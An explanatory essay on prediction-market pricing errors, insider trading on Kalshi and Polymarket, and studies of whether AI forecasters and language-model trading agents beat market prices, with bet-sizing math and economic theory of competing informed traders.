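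If YES is too expensive, a trader could sell it in every single-name market. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that this would have earned $9.91 million before fees, more than twice the $4.58 million that makers earned from trading on both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market. The worst fifth of the markets all resolved YES, and some of the buyers had probably known they would. A maker who also bids for YES buys some cheaply from people who wrongly expect NO, which offsets part of those losses.

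Makers can thus profit from a wrong price for years without correcting it. Since late 2024, Kalshi's trading volume has grown, and single-name takers have become more likely to pick the losing side. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this to optimistic buyers arriving faster than money willing to bet against them. AI could plausibly help, because a forecaster that could tell which YES contracts were too expensive could sell only those, and would be less likely to sell to someone who knew the answer.

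Makers can also get some warning from the orders themselves, as the market maker does in Kyle's model. In single-name markets, makers lost an average of $12 on the next $500 of trades after the most one-sided trading, but gained $41 after the most balanced trading. Broad markets showed no such pattern, because a run of buying there often follows a rise in Bitcoin or share prices that may soon reverse.

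### Long shots that cost too much

Bürgi and colleagues found another lasting error in Kalshi's prices. They recorded daily prices for 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, over the last ten days before each market closed. Prices were informative and grew more accurate towards the close, but long shots were too expensive. People who bought contracts for ten cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias, which is well known from horse racing.

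Takers lost an average of 31.46% and makers 9.64%. Before fees, one side's gain is the other's loss, but both averages can be negative because they are averages of percentages, which count each contract equally rather than each dollar. If YES costs five cents and fails, its buyer loses 100%, while the buyer of NO gains five cents on 95, or 5.3%. The average of the two is a loss of 47%, even though the same five cents went from one person to the other.

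In markets that run for months, favorites' prices are low partly because traders have to wait for their payout. The wait doesn't explain the low prices here, because ten days' interest on 95 cents is about a tenth of a cent. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Takers do worse because people with the most extreme beliefs would rather accept a posted price than risk missing the trade.

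The bias was nearly as large in the busiest markets as in most others, so more trading did not remove it. There are signs that it weakened in 2025. Traders who want to correct it must buy favorites, and the profits from doing so build slowly. A 95-cent contract that pays out 98% of the time gains three cents on average, and one failure loses as much as 19 successes earn.

### The skilled 3% on Polymarket

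Polymarket's public records let researchers follow individual accounts. Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues at London Business School and Yale used them in 2026 to study whose trades made prices accurate. Their data covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. They compared each account's trades with trades in random directions to see whether it did better than chance.

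About 3.1% of accounts qualified as skilled. According to LeCompte's summary in *Wisdom of a Few?*, these traders and the market makers (another 0.1% of accounts) took more than 30% of all profits. The skilled traders' orders predicted outcomes and moved prices towards them. Everyone else supplied about 70% of the volume but almost none of the information, according to Macey and Enriques. Gómez-Cram argues in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the usual explanation for the markets' accuracy, the wisdom of crowds, is therefore wrong.

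A test of this many accounts is bound to mistake some lucky traders for skilled ones, so a better check is whether skill lasts. Of the accounts labeled skilled, 44% still qualified on trades outside the original sample, which is far more than the 3% or so we would expect if the label meant nothing, but still less than half. High profits are a poor guide to skill, since only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

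The result supports the marginal-trader hypothesis on a much larger scale than Iowa's. But "skilled" covers several abilities. Macey and Enriques list better analysis, quick reactions to news and trading on contradictory prices among the methods of skilled accounts, which traded in 78 markets on average. We can't tell from the study how much of the accuracy came from good judgment about the future, the ability that AI forecasters are supposed to have.

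### Profits that don't improve the forecast

A trade makes a price more accurate when it adds information that would otherwise have arrived later or not at all. The benefit depends on how long the delay would have been. If a trader works out in June that the chance of a December rate cut is 70% and moves the price from 60 to 70, everybody who consults the market has a better forecast for months. The sniper who buys after a goal corrects the price only about a second before the maker would have, so the sniper's $89 is almost entirely a transfer from the maker.

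Some traders also profit from knowing how the exchange works. Schmitz and Rothschild (2019), in *Understanding market functionality and trading success*, studied all 6,160 people who traded PredictIt's contracts on the 2016 Iowa caucuses, the first votes in choosing the presidential candidates. There were often two ways to make the same bet. With two candidates left, for example, YES on one pays exactly when NO on the other does, but one may cost 45 cents and the other 40. A trader can save those five cents without learning anything about Iowa. Finding the cheaper way predicted traders' profits better than how much they risked or whether they traded in and out like someone following the news. These abilities tend to go together, so the study can't fully separate their effects.

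A third case falls between the other two. In January 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during its earnings interview. About three minutes in, one of its chief executives said "Warner Brothers", and the price of YES rose to roughly 90 cents. Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase. Traders who had read them bought NO for the next 40 minutes, pushing YES below 40 cents, and makers lost $85,407. The price became, by Bartlett and O'Hara's account, a better estimate of what the contract would pay, but the correction gave no information about Netflix's plans.

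### Insiders

People with inside information are the best-informed traders, so they ought to improve prices most. The contract on the winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from below two cents to well above 70 in the hours before the announcement, apparently because someone traded on advance knowledge of the result. Macey and Enriques regard this as the market working properly. They argue that the case for letting informed people trade is stronger in prediction markets than in stock markets, because share prices also help determine which companies get money to invest, while a prediction market produces only a forecast. They see any problem with the leak as one for the Norwegian institution that failed to keep the secret.

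The benefit in that case was small, however, because everyone else would have learned the winner for free a few hours later. It also came at the expense of the people who sold the winning contract at two cents.

Informed trading sometimes hardly improves the price. Suspicious trades on whether Nicolás Maduro would be out of power in Venezuela by January 31, 2026 made about $485,000 on $38,533, at an average price of 7.4 cents. They had no noticeable effect on the price, according to a study by Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir that Macey and Enriques cite. People who read the price as a forecast therefore got almost nothing from the insider's knowledge. Kyle's model explains why an insider would want to avoid moving the price, since the insider earns more when it moves less.

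Few cases of insider trading are known. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 967 accounts as likely insiders. These accounts made up 0.2% of Polymarket's volume and 1.3% of its profits, and appeared in 6% of markets. crypto.news reports that they moved prices faster than other accounts did, but only in isolated markets. The method detects conspicuous trades, so it would miss a careful insider. Mitts and Ofir searched more broadly and flagged 210,718 combinations of an account and a market, with $143 million in profit. But the flagged traders chose the winning side 75.0% of the time, only slightly more than the 74.4% implied by the prices they paid, so most of them were probably not insiders. The most suspicious trades provide the strongest evidence of inside knowledge, but even for those, the records can't show how the trader knew.

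The first argument against insiders is that they drive away makers. In a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, a bookmaker facing too many insiders stops taking bets and the market closes. Bartlett and O'Hara saw no sign of this on Kalshi, where makers kept trading profitably for two and a half years in the markets with the most informed traders. But those makers depended on people who overpay for YES. If AI advice taught such people to bet better or persuaded them to stop, makers could earn too little to cover their losses from the same amount of insider trading.

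A second argument is that insider trading can expose secrets. Polymarket's trades are public, so a large bet from a new account can warn the target of an operation even if the price doesn't move. The chance to profit also gives thousands of people with access to secrets a reason to use them. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about a covert operation to make more than $409,000, in the first American criminal case about insider trading on a prediction market. A month later, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making about $1.2 million from Google's unpublished list of the year's most popular searches.

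The exchanges have different rules on insider trading. Kalshi bans anyone with access to nonpublic information about a contract's subject from trading that contract. Polymarket mostly follows the rule for American securities, under which trading is illegal if it breaches a duty to the source of the information. The fraternity members who bet on Bezos would break Kalshi's rule but perhaps not Polymarket's, because the stepson may have been free to talk about the family's plans.

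Macey and Enriques favor the narrower rule because a general ban would also discourage research. A campaign consultant who pays for a private poll has nonpublic information, and it is useful for the price to reflect it. Bartlett and O'Hara don't take a side. They expect a general ban to prevent some trades that move prices towards the truth, but under the narrower rule the public keeps losing money to people who already know the answer.

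Trading by people who can change the outcome is harder to defend. The chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange once ended an earnings call by reading out the words that people had bet on. Suppose a contract on one such word costs ten cents, and a friend of the executive buys 10,000. If the executive then says the word, the friend makes $9,000. The purchases may push the price up to 90 cents beforehand, which would give the market an excellent Brier score. But the executive would have said the word only because people could bet on it. A better forecaster doesn't solve this problem, because the executive can look at the price before deciding whether to say the word.

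Macey and Enriques would bar exchanges from offering such contracts. They compare them to life insurance on a stranger, which the law does not recognize because it gives the holder a reason to want the stranger dead. Such a ban would be hard to limit, because a tennis player can also lose on purpose, a footballer can make a defeat more likely, and Kalshi depends on sport for most of its volume. Both exchanges have instead barred athletes from betting on their own sports and candidates from betting on their own races, but they still have to detect bets placed through friends.

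## Whether AI forecasters beat market prices

Researchers can test for good judgment more easily in AI forecasters than in Polymarket's skilled accounts, because they can ask a model for a probability, record the market price at the same moment and wait for the outcome. They usually compare the model's probability with the market price by Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

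### Why an accurate forecaster can lose money

A forecaster who copies every market price has the same Brier score as the market but no reason to trade. A trader can profit only on contracts where their probability differs from the price. They must also be right, on average, about whether the price is too high or too low, and the price must be off by more than the spread and the fee.

A trader can pick the winning side most of the time and still lose money. Someone who pays 90 cents for contracts with an 85% chance of paying $1 will, on average, win 17 bets out of 20 and lose five cents per contract. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training a language model to pick the right side more often made its trading results worse. The most accurate version lost 14.8%.

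Whether a more accurate forecaster makes money also depends on the sizes of its bets. Suppose eleven contracts all cost 50 cents. A forecaster correctly gives one of them an 80% chance, but gives each of the other ten a 54% chance when the true chance is 46%. The forecaster's average Brier score is better than the market's because its large improvement on one contract outweighs its small errors on the other ten. But a trader who buys one of each contract expects to gain 30 cents on the first and lose four cents on each of the others, for a total loss of ten cents. If the trader instead buys one contract for every percentage point of disagreement, the expected gain on the first is $9.00 and the expected loss on the other ten is $1.60 in total.

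*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* proves that this second rule works in general. Write *p* for the forecast, *q* for the price and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. A trader who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, or NO contracts if the number is negative, makes

2(*p* − *q*)(*y* − *q*) = [(*q* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²] + (*p* − *q*)².

The left side is profit before costs. The bracketed term is the forecaster's advantage over the price on the Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement, which is never negative. So anyone with a better average Brier score than the market will profit from this rule if costs are low enough. The paper also proves that essentially no other rule guarantees this.

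The formula also shows how a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can make money. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, its true chance of paying $1 is 60%, and a trader believes the chance is 90%. The price is off by 10 percentage points and the trader by 30, but the trader buys YES and makes an average of ten cents per contract.

### The Kelly rule

The best-known rule for sizing bets comes from the physicist John Kelly, who published it in 1956. It makes a trader's money grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. If a contract has probability *p* and costs *c*, including fees, the trader should bet this share of their money:

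*f* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

For a true probability of 55% and a price of 50 cents, the share is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. The trader's money grows by 10% with probability 0.55 and shrinks by 10% with probability 0.45, so the average logarithmic growth per bet is

0.55 × ln(1.10) + 0.45 × ln(0.90) = 0.0050, or about 0.5%.

Now add two cents of costs, which is slightly more than Kalshi's fee at this price.

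| | No costs | Two-cent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge per contract | 5 cents | 3 cents |
| Share of money to bet | 10% | 6.25% |
| Average growth per bet | 0.50% | 0.18% |
| Bets needed to double the money at that rate | 138 | 384 |

The cost reduces the edge by two-fifths and growth by almost two-thirds, because growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge. A forecaster only a little better than the market may therefore gain almost nothing from that advantage.

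Overconfidence is also expensive. Suppose a contract is priced at 50 cents, there are no trading costs, and the trader believes the chance is 60% when it is really 55%. Under the Kelly rule, they would bet 20% of their money, and their average growth would fall just below zero even though every bet has a real five-cent edge. Many traders bet only a quarter of the Kelly amount for this reason. Here that would be 5%, and the trader's money would grow by an average of about 0.38% per bet.

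With more than two outcomes, a forecaster who beats the market's Brier score can still lose money by following the Kelly rule. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* gives an example in which three contracts cost 80, 10 and 10 cents and their true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster's probabilities are 64%, 32% and 4%, which are very wrong but have a slightly better Brier score than the prices. Under the Kelly rule, the trader splits each dollar in those proportions. On average, the first contract pays back eight cents and the others 32 cents each, for a loss of 28 cents on the dollar.

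### The same forecasts with different bets

Wang and colleagues wanted to separate forecasting from betting because of an earlier benchmark, Prophet Arena, which Qingchuan Yang and colleagues published in 2025. Wang and colleagues say that leading language models produced probabilities as good as the market's on that benchmark but did not break even.

Wang and colleagues tested five betting rules on forecasts that their trading program, Raven-Agent, had already made on Polymarket. Each rule used the same forecasts and prices.

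| Rule | Trades | Total stake | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 wherever the edge exceeded five percentage points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that passed checks on liquidity, confidence and risk | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| The same 42 trades, with stakes based on a quarter of the Kelly bet | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

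The second rule did badly because the forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.329, which is worse than always answering 50%, and the forecasts furthest from the market price were often the most wrong. Betting in proportion to the gap between forecast and price protects only a forecaster who is more accurate than the price.

The last row is weak evidence that good betting rules can make a poor forecaster profitable. It covers 42 trades, some of them unresolved and valued at current prices, and larger stakes on a few winners could account for the whole change from loss to profit. The table does show that one set of forecasts can produce very different returns. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object to measuring forecasting by profit because profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk.

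### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi without human help. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Each model could search the web, keep notes and put up to 15% of its account into one market.

All six models lost money over the 57 days. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 lost the least, at 16.0%, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lost the most, at 30.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost 20.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.9%. Models that did more research did not do better.

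Trading costs must explain part of the losses. Spreads of two to five cents were common, and Zhang and colleagues valued each position at the best bid, so a model that bought at 50 cents when the best bid was 48 was immediately down 4%. But costs don't explain the ranking, because Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades and lost less than Grok 4.1 Fast, which made 129.

The same models also traded real money on Polymarket from February 9 to March 9 and lost an average of only 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues could not separate three possible explanations for the smaller loss. The models could search all of Polymarket for promising markets, while on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of contracts. Polymarket also charged almost no fees for most of that period. Finally, the models together made about 17 trades a day on Polymarket, compared with 51 on Kalshi, so they may have put less money at risk.

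Grok 4.1 Fast had the best result on Polymarket; it made no trades, so it lost no money. Another xAI model won 71.4% of its settled bets there but still lost 1.85%.

These were leading models at the start of 2026, but they are now old. Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models with simulated money for three days in March. The newer models' results ranged from a 10% loss to a 6% gain, but three days is too short to learn anything from them.

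### Where the models fall behind

A trading loss doesn't show what went wrong with the forecasts. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) examined this using 150 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket. Starting on September 14, 2026, they searched the web every two days for news on each question and saved the results. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the models the saved pages in chronological order and asked for a probability at each step, without showing them the market price.

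Saving the pages in advance prevented the models from seeing the answers. When Tao and colleagues later repeated some of the searches and asked for only older pages, the results still revealed the outcome for as many as 92% of the questions. With these results, one model's Brier score improved to 0.080. A trading strategy can therefore appear to do well on past events only because its search results contained information from after those events.

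With the saved pages, every model did worse than the market. At the last step before each event, the market's Brier score was 0.176 and the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after the questions had resolved, scored 0.208 in a later check. Without any search results, all of them did worse than always answering 50%.

The models almost matched the market on standard sports bets, such as who would win a match. Nearly all the market's lead came from other subjects, including album sales, film reviews and awards. The models were about as well calibrated as the market but only about half as good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

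Tao and colleagues then examined the 111 worst cases, in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. They attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not received as to information the models had misread. For one album, every search service returned sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. Market prices implied a 99% chance that it would sell more than 50,000, and it sold 61,000.

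In one case of misreading, a contract would pay only if more than 225 ships went through the Panama Canal that week. The models had read that the canal could handle at most 226, but three of the four still put the chance of a payout between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

A language model with access to the outcomes classified each case by cause. Hindsight makes it easier to find a fact that pointed the right way, so the share of cases attributed to missing information may be too high. Still, switching search services changed a model's score by as much as 0.043, while the four models differed by only 0.027. This supports the view that finding information was a large part of the problem.

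In simulated trading, Tao and colleagues bet a dollar whenever a model's forecast differed from the market price by more than five percentage points. These bets, held until the outcome, lost between 3.7 and 5.7 cents per dollar on average, though the results varied too much to rule out a small profit. A blend of forecasts and prices that gave the market 80% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone, so there was no sign that the forecasts contained useful information missing from the price.

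ForecastGym measures what fairly ordinary models can do with ordinary research. It did not test the strongest models of late 2026, and its models could not follow up their own leads because a separate program had planned all the searches.

### Models that did better than the price

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* found a few models that beat the market. It used 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on past Kalshi and Polymarket events, each recorded with the price at the time. Three of the models had significantly better Brier scores than the prices. With bets proportional to disagreement, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* calculated these returns on the money staked:

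| Model | Simulated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9% | 27.4% to 50.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 29.0% | 16.7% to 42.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.7% | 14.4% to 41.4% |

Most of the other models lost money. The simulation used the posted bid and ask prices but assumed the trades would not move them, so in practice returns would shrink as bets grew.

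The team also ran a live test on Kalshi in April and May 2026. A program based on Gemini 3 started with $200 and had $360.67 after 26 days, after paying $26.31 in fees. It won barely half its bets. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%, so a few bets made most of the money. The average order was for 11 contracts, so the test provides little evidence about how an order for 10,000 would do.

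Such a short test can't establish that a forecaster beats the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's. That is a large advantage, equal to giving the true probability every time when the market price is off by 14 cents. Detecting an advantage half that size takes about four times as many forecasts.

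The three models' success does not contradict the failures in ForecastGym, because the tests used different questions, prompts and sources of information. Together, the results suggest that a well-chosen recent model can beat market prices but a typical one does not.

### Matching the best people

AI forecasters have done better against people than against prices. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. A system from the startup Cassi AI was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

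Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024, so the AI systems were compared only with past human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute had listed the same problem among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because its people and bots answer the same new questions. In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference is far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot in summer 2026.

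Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting startup Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on August 20 a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten spots. By November, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had concluded that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems.

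But a trader has to beat the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the prices. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, which is needed because some of the 527 sets would look good by luck.

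Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that both should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand, and both beat the market on that test. However, the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

Many of the AI systems had seen a slightly older market price before they answered. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts less accurate.

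Many of the 527 entries are old models, so the count understates what the best current systems can do. But even the superforecasters only just beat the market price. An AI that matches them may have a small edge over the market, but costs can take much of that edge, as the Kelly example shows.

### From $35 to $2 million

Some startups nevertheless report large profits. The founder of Preseen told the author of Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by general rises and falls in share prices, and said it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

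Preseen's account grew about 57,000-fold. At the 0.18% growth per bet in the Kelly example, that would take about 6,000 bets, or 28 a day. Each bet would use 6.25% of the account, so Preseen would have had to reinvest the whole account nearly twice a day. The result is easier to explain with a ten-cent edge after costs, which gives growth of about 2% per bet and requires only about 540 bets, or fewer than three a day. The profits therefore suggest that the AI found large pricing errors, contracts that resolved within hours, or both.

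Profits like these are compatible with the losses in other tests, partly because the startups use specialized systems. Metaculus estimated that a good forecasting program improves a model as much as nine months of general progress would, and several people in the field thought this was too low. FutureSearch's program consulted 212 sources for a single question about the common cold. Research like that might have found the missing information in ForecastGym.

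The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, which is less than a person's time would cost but a lot for a small bet. A trader with an edge of three cents per contract would need to buy 267 contracts to earn back the $8. At that price, Preseen's $35 would have paid for four forecasts and left $3 to bet, so its real investment was probably much larger than $35.

A benchmark scores every question, but a trader can also skip the thousands of contracts whose prices look about right. In the live test with $200, the program made 1,605 forecasts and completed only 236 orders. An AI that is no better than the market on average can still make money if it recognizes the few prices that are badly wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, a skilled person might need several hours to find such a market and several more to analyze it, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The AI can therefore earn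 more than an equally accurate person, even if it is slower than the bots that trade on breaking news.

High returns are easier to earn with small stakes. Betting 6.25% of $35 takes about $2, which almost any order book can absorb. The same share of $2 million is $125,000, which would move the price in many markets by more than the trader's edge. According to the blog, Preseen's founder said it could not multiply its money by as much again, because its AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems had started competing for the rest.

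Finally, people hear mostly about the traders who win. If every price were fair, a trader who never borrowed would have at most a one-in-57,000 chance of multiplying their money 57,000 times, however they bet. Polymarket's records for 2023 to 2025 contain 1.72 million accounts, so if all of them had tried, about 30 could have succeeded by luck alone.

Luck is a less likely explanation for Preseen, because its AI also finished third in the spring Metaculus Cup and first in a Metaculus tournament on finance, although its entry in the summer cup had fallen to about 40th by July. But a founder whose AI lost the $35 would have had less reason to mention it at a conference, so Preseen's profit is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader earns.

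The average trader must lose money after fees. Current evidence suggests that a few specialized systems beat market prices by choosing their bets carefully, while most general models that trade on their own do not. All the published real-money trading tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they may understate what the newest models can earn.

### AI agents for ordinary investors

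Most people who let an AI trade for them do not have a system like Preseen's. In September 2026, the American investing app Public began offering AI agents that can trade on Kalshi. Customers describe a strategy in ordinary language, and the AI turns it into fixed rules, such as buying a contract when its odds change (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The customer has to approve the rules and the agent can't trade outside them, so the AI helps with watching the market and trading quickly but doesn't come up with the strategy.

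Other products leave more of the decision to the model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a service on which customers funded 3,505 accounts in February and March 2026. A copy of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-235B managed each account and traded cryptocurrency for 21 days. Customers could still adjust its settings and write instructions for it.

Tests on shares give little reason to expect good results from general agents of this kind. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six of them with public prices and news headlines. Some beat a fund that tracks the American stock market, but their profits came from being invested while the market moved, not from skill in choosing shares. A simple trend-following rule made more than any of them. The agents earned just as much without the headlines, and changing their instructions affected how much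 they invested but not what they bought.

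## What happens when most traders use similar AI

McShevitz's objection is about a market where nearly everyone has a good AI forecaster. No such market exists yet, so most of the evidence comes from economic theory and experiments with small groups of AI agents. In the simplest case, all the traders' AIs estimate the same probability.

### Many traders with the same forecast

In Kyle's model, a single informed trader holds back and on average moves the price only halfway to the true value. When *n* traders know the value, each has to allow for what the other *n* − 1 will order. As before, β is the size of each trader's order per cent of mispricing and λ is the price impact of one contract. The other traders' orders leave a fraction 1 − λ(*n* − 1)β of the gap, and each trader's best order closes half of what the others leave:

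λβ = [1 − λ(*n* − 1)β] / 2, which gives λβ = 1/(*n* + 1).

Together, the *n* traders therefore close *n*/(*n* + 1) of the gap. Their total expected profit is

σ√Σ₀ × √*n*/(*n* + 1),

where σ again measures noise trading and Σ₀ the initial uncertainty. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, derive both results as a special case of a more general model. In the earlier Fed example, the price is 60 cents, the better estimate is 70 and σ√Σ₀ is $100.

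| Informed traders | Share of gap closed | Average price | Contracts each trader buys | Total profit | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65.0 cents | 1,000 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 9 | 90% | 69.0 cents | 333 | $30.00 | $3.33 |
| 99 | 99% | 69.9 cents | 101 | $9.95 | $0.10 |

Nine traders would earn $50 between them if they bought only 1,000 contracts in total. They buy 3,000 because each trader ignores how much its own purchases raise the price for the other eight.

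The noise traders' combined loss, which equals the informed traders' profit, falls from $50 to less than $10. Vives (2009) explains in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* that competing informed traders can't restrict their orders enough to hide what they know, so market makers face less risk from them and the market becomes deeper. In the example, each contract moves the price a fifth as much with 99 informed traders as with a single informed trader.

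A single round of trading still leaves 1% of the gap open. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models identically informed traders who trade repeatedly, and finds that they reveal most of their information very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, they reveal all of it immediately. This is the closest that economic theory comes to McShevitz's claim. In *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1994), risk-averse traders also use their information early, because waiting exposes them to uncertain future prices.

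### Traders who know different things

Two AIs built on the same language model can still have different information if they search in different places. In ForecastGym, changing the search service affected scores more than changing the model did.

Traders with different information have a reason to wait. Suppose one AI has read a regional survey of employers and another has a better account of how the Fed's committee votes. When the first one buys, the market maker sees only that total demand has risen. The second AI knows how much of the demand was its own, so it can infer the first one's information more precisely than the market maker can. A trader who buys early therefore reveals more to a rival than to the market maker. Vives calls this a waiting game, in which each trader tries to get the other to reveal information first. He credits the analysis to Foster and Viswanathan (1996), whose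 simulations also showed that prices reveal less when the traders' information is less alike.

Waiting can make the price less accurate than it would be with one informed trader. *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders* (Back, Cao and Willard, 2000) proves that, from some date onward, a market with several differently informed traders is less efficient than a market with just one. So much private information remains near the end that almost anyone who trades moves the price sharply. An earlier version of this work, *Imperfect Competition in Securities Markets with Diversely Informed Traders* (Cao, 1995), finds that as the traders' information becomes more alike, the outcome approaches the case where the price reveals it immediately.

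Under Dridi and Germain's formulas, if nine traders' forecasts each contain an independent error as large as the original uncertainty, the price after a single round removes 75% of the variance instead of 90%. But the traders earn $35.36 in total instead of $30, because the errors weaken the competition between them. With 99 such traders, the price removes 97% of the variance and total profit falls to $13.80. Different information can keep a gap open for longer, but it doesn't protect profits from a large number of competitors. Dridi and Germain also describe a case in which total profit never vanishes, but it requires each trader's information to get worse as more traders join.

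### Who pays for the research

The table assumes that forecasts are free, but FutureSearch's forecast about the common cold cost $8. In the Fed example, four traders could each make $10, enough to cover that cost, but five would make only $7.45 each. The fifth trader would therefore stay out, and the price would close four-fifths of the gap. If forecasts cost ten cents, 99 traders could afford one. The gap would close completely only with infinitely many traders, each making zero profit, so the forecast would have to be free.

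*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that a market can never be perfectly efficient when research is costly. If prices already reflected all the available information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to do so. But then prices would reflect no information, and someone could profit from gathering it. The market settles at what the paper calls "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough to pay for the research.

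In their model, each trader chooses between paying *c* dollars for research and inferring what they can from the price. The price is an imperfect guide because it also moves when the supply of the asset changes at random. People switch to whichever choice is better until the two are equally good, which happens when

variance left for those who rely on the price ÷ variance left for those who do the research = *e*^(2*ac*),

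where *a* is the traders' aversion to risk. Consider people with *a* = 0.001 per dollar, who would each pay about $5 to avoid tossing a coin for $100. If research costs $50, *ac* is 0.05 and the ratio is 1.105. Those who rely on the price alone face about 10.5% more variance.

For a contract that pays a dollar or nothing, the remaining variance is the Brier score that a person can expect if they make the best use of their information. The table assumes that the researchers' score is 0.200. The translation into Brier scores is only rough, because Grossman and Stiglitz's formula is for payoffs that follow a bell curve.

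| Cost of research | Extra variance | Brier score of the price | Typical error in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10.5% | 0.221 | 14.5 cents |
| $5 | 1.0% | 0.202 | 4.5 cents |
| $0.50 | 0.1% | 0.2002 | 1.4 cents |

A trader who finds a 14.5-cent error would buy about 725 contracts and expect to make $105. Around half of that compensates for the risk, which leaves about $50 for the research.

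AI that makes research a hundred times cheaper therefore reduces the typical error only about tenfold, from 14.5 cents to 1.4. The error shrinks with the square root of the cost because a smaller error reduces both the trader's profit per contract and the number of contracts the trader buys. On many contracts, an error of 1.4 cents is also smaller than the spread and fee, so even cheaper research would make no difference to takers.

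The condition doesn't depend on the amount of noise. Extra noise makes prices less informative at first, but more traders then do research, until prices are as informative as before. If research becomes so cheap that every trader does it, the condition no longer applies. Grossman and Stiglitz expected such a market to be thin, because traders who all hold the same belief have little reason to trade.

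### Why anyone would take the other side

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, went further and proved that even people with different information may have no reason to trade. Their example is a bet between two people, here called Anna and Ben. Anna wins a dollar from Ben if the Fed cuts rates and pays him a dollar if it doesn't. There are five possible situations:

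| Situation | Probability of this situation and a cut | Probability of this situation and no cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

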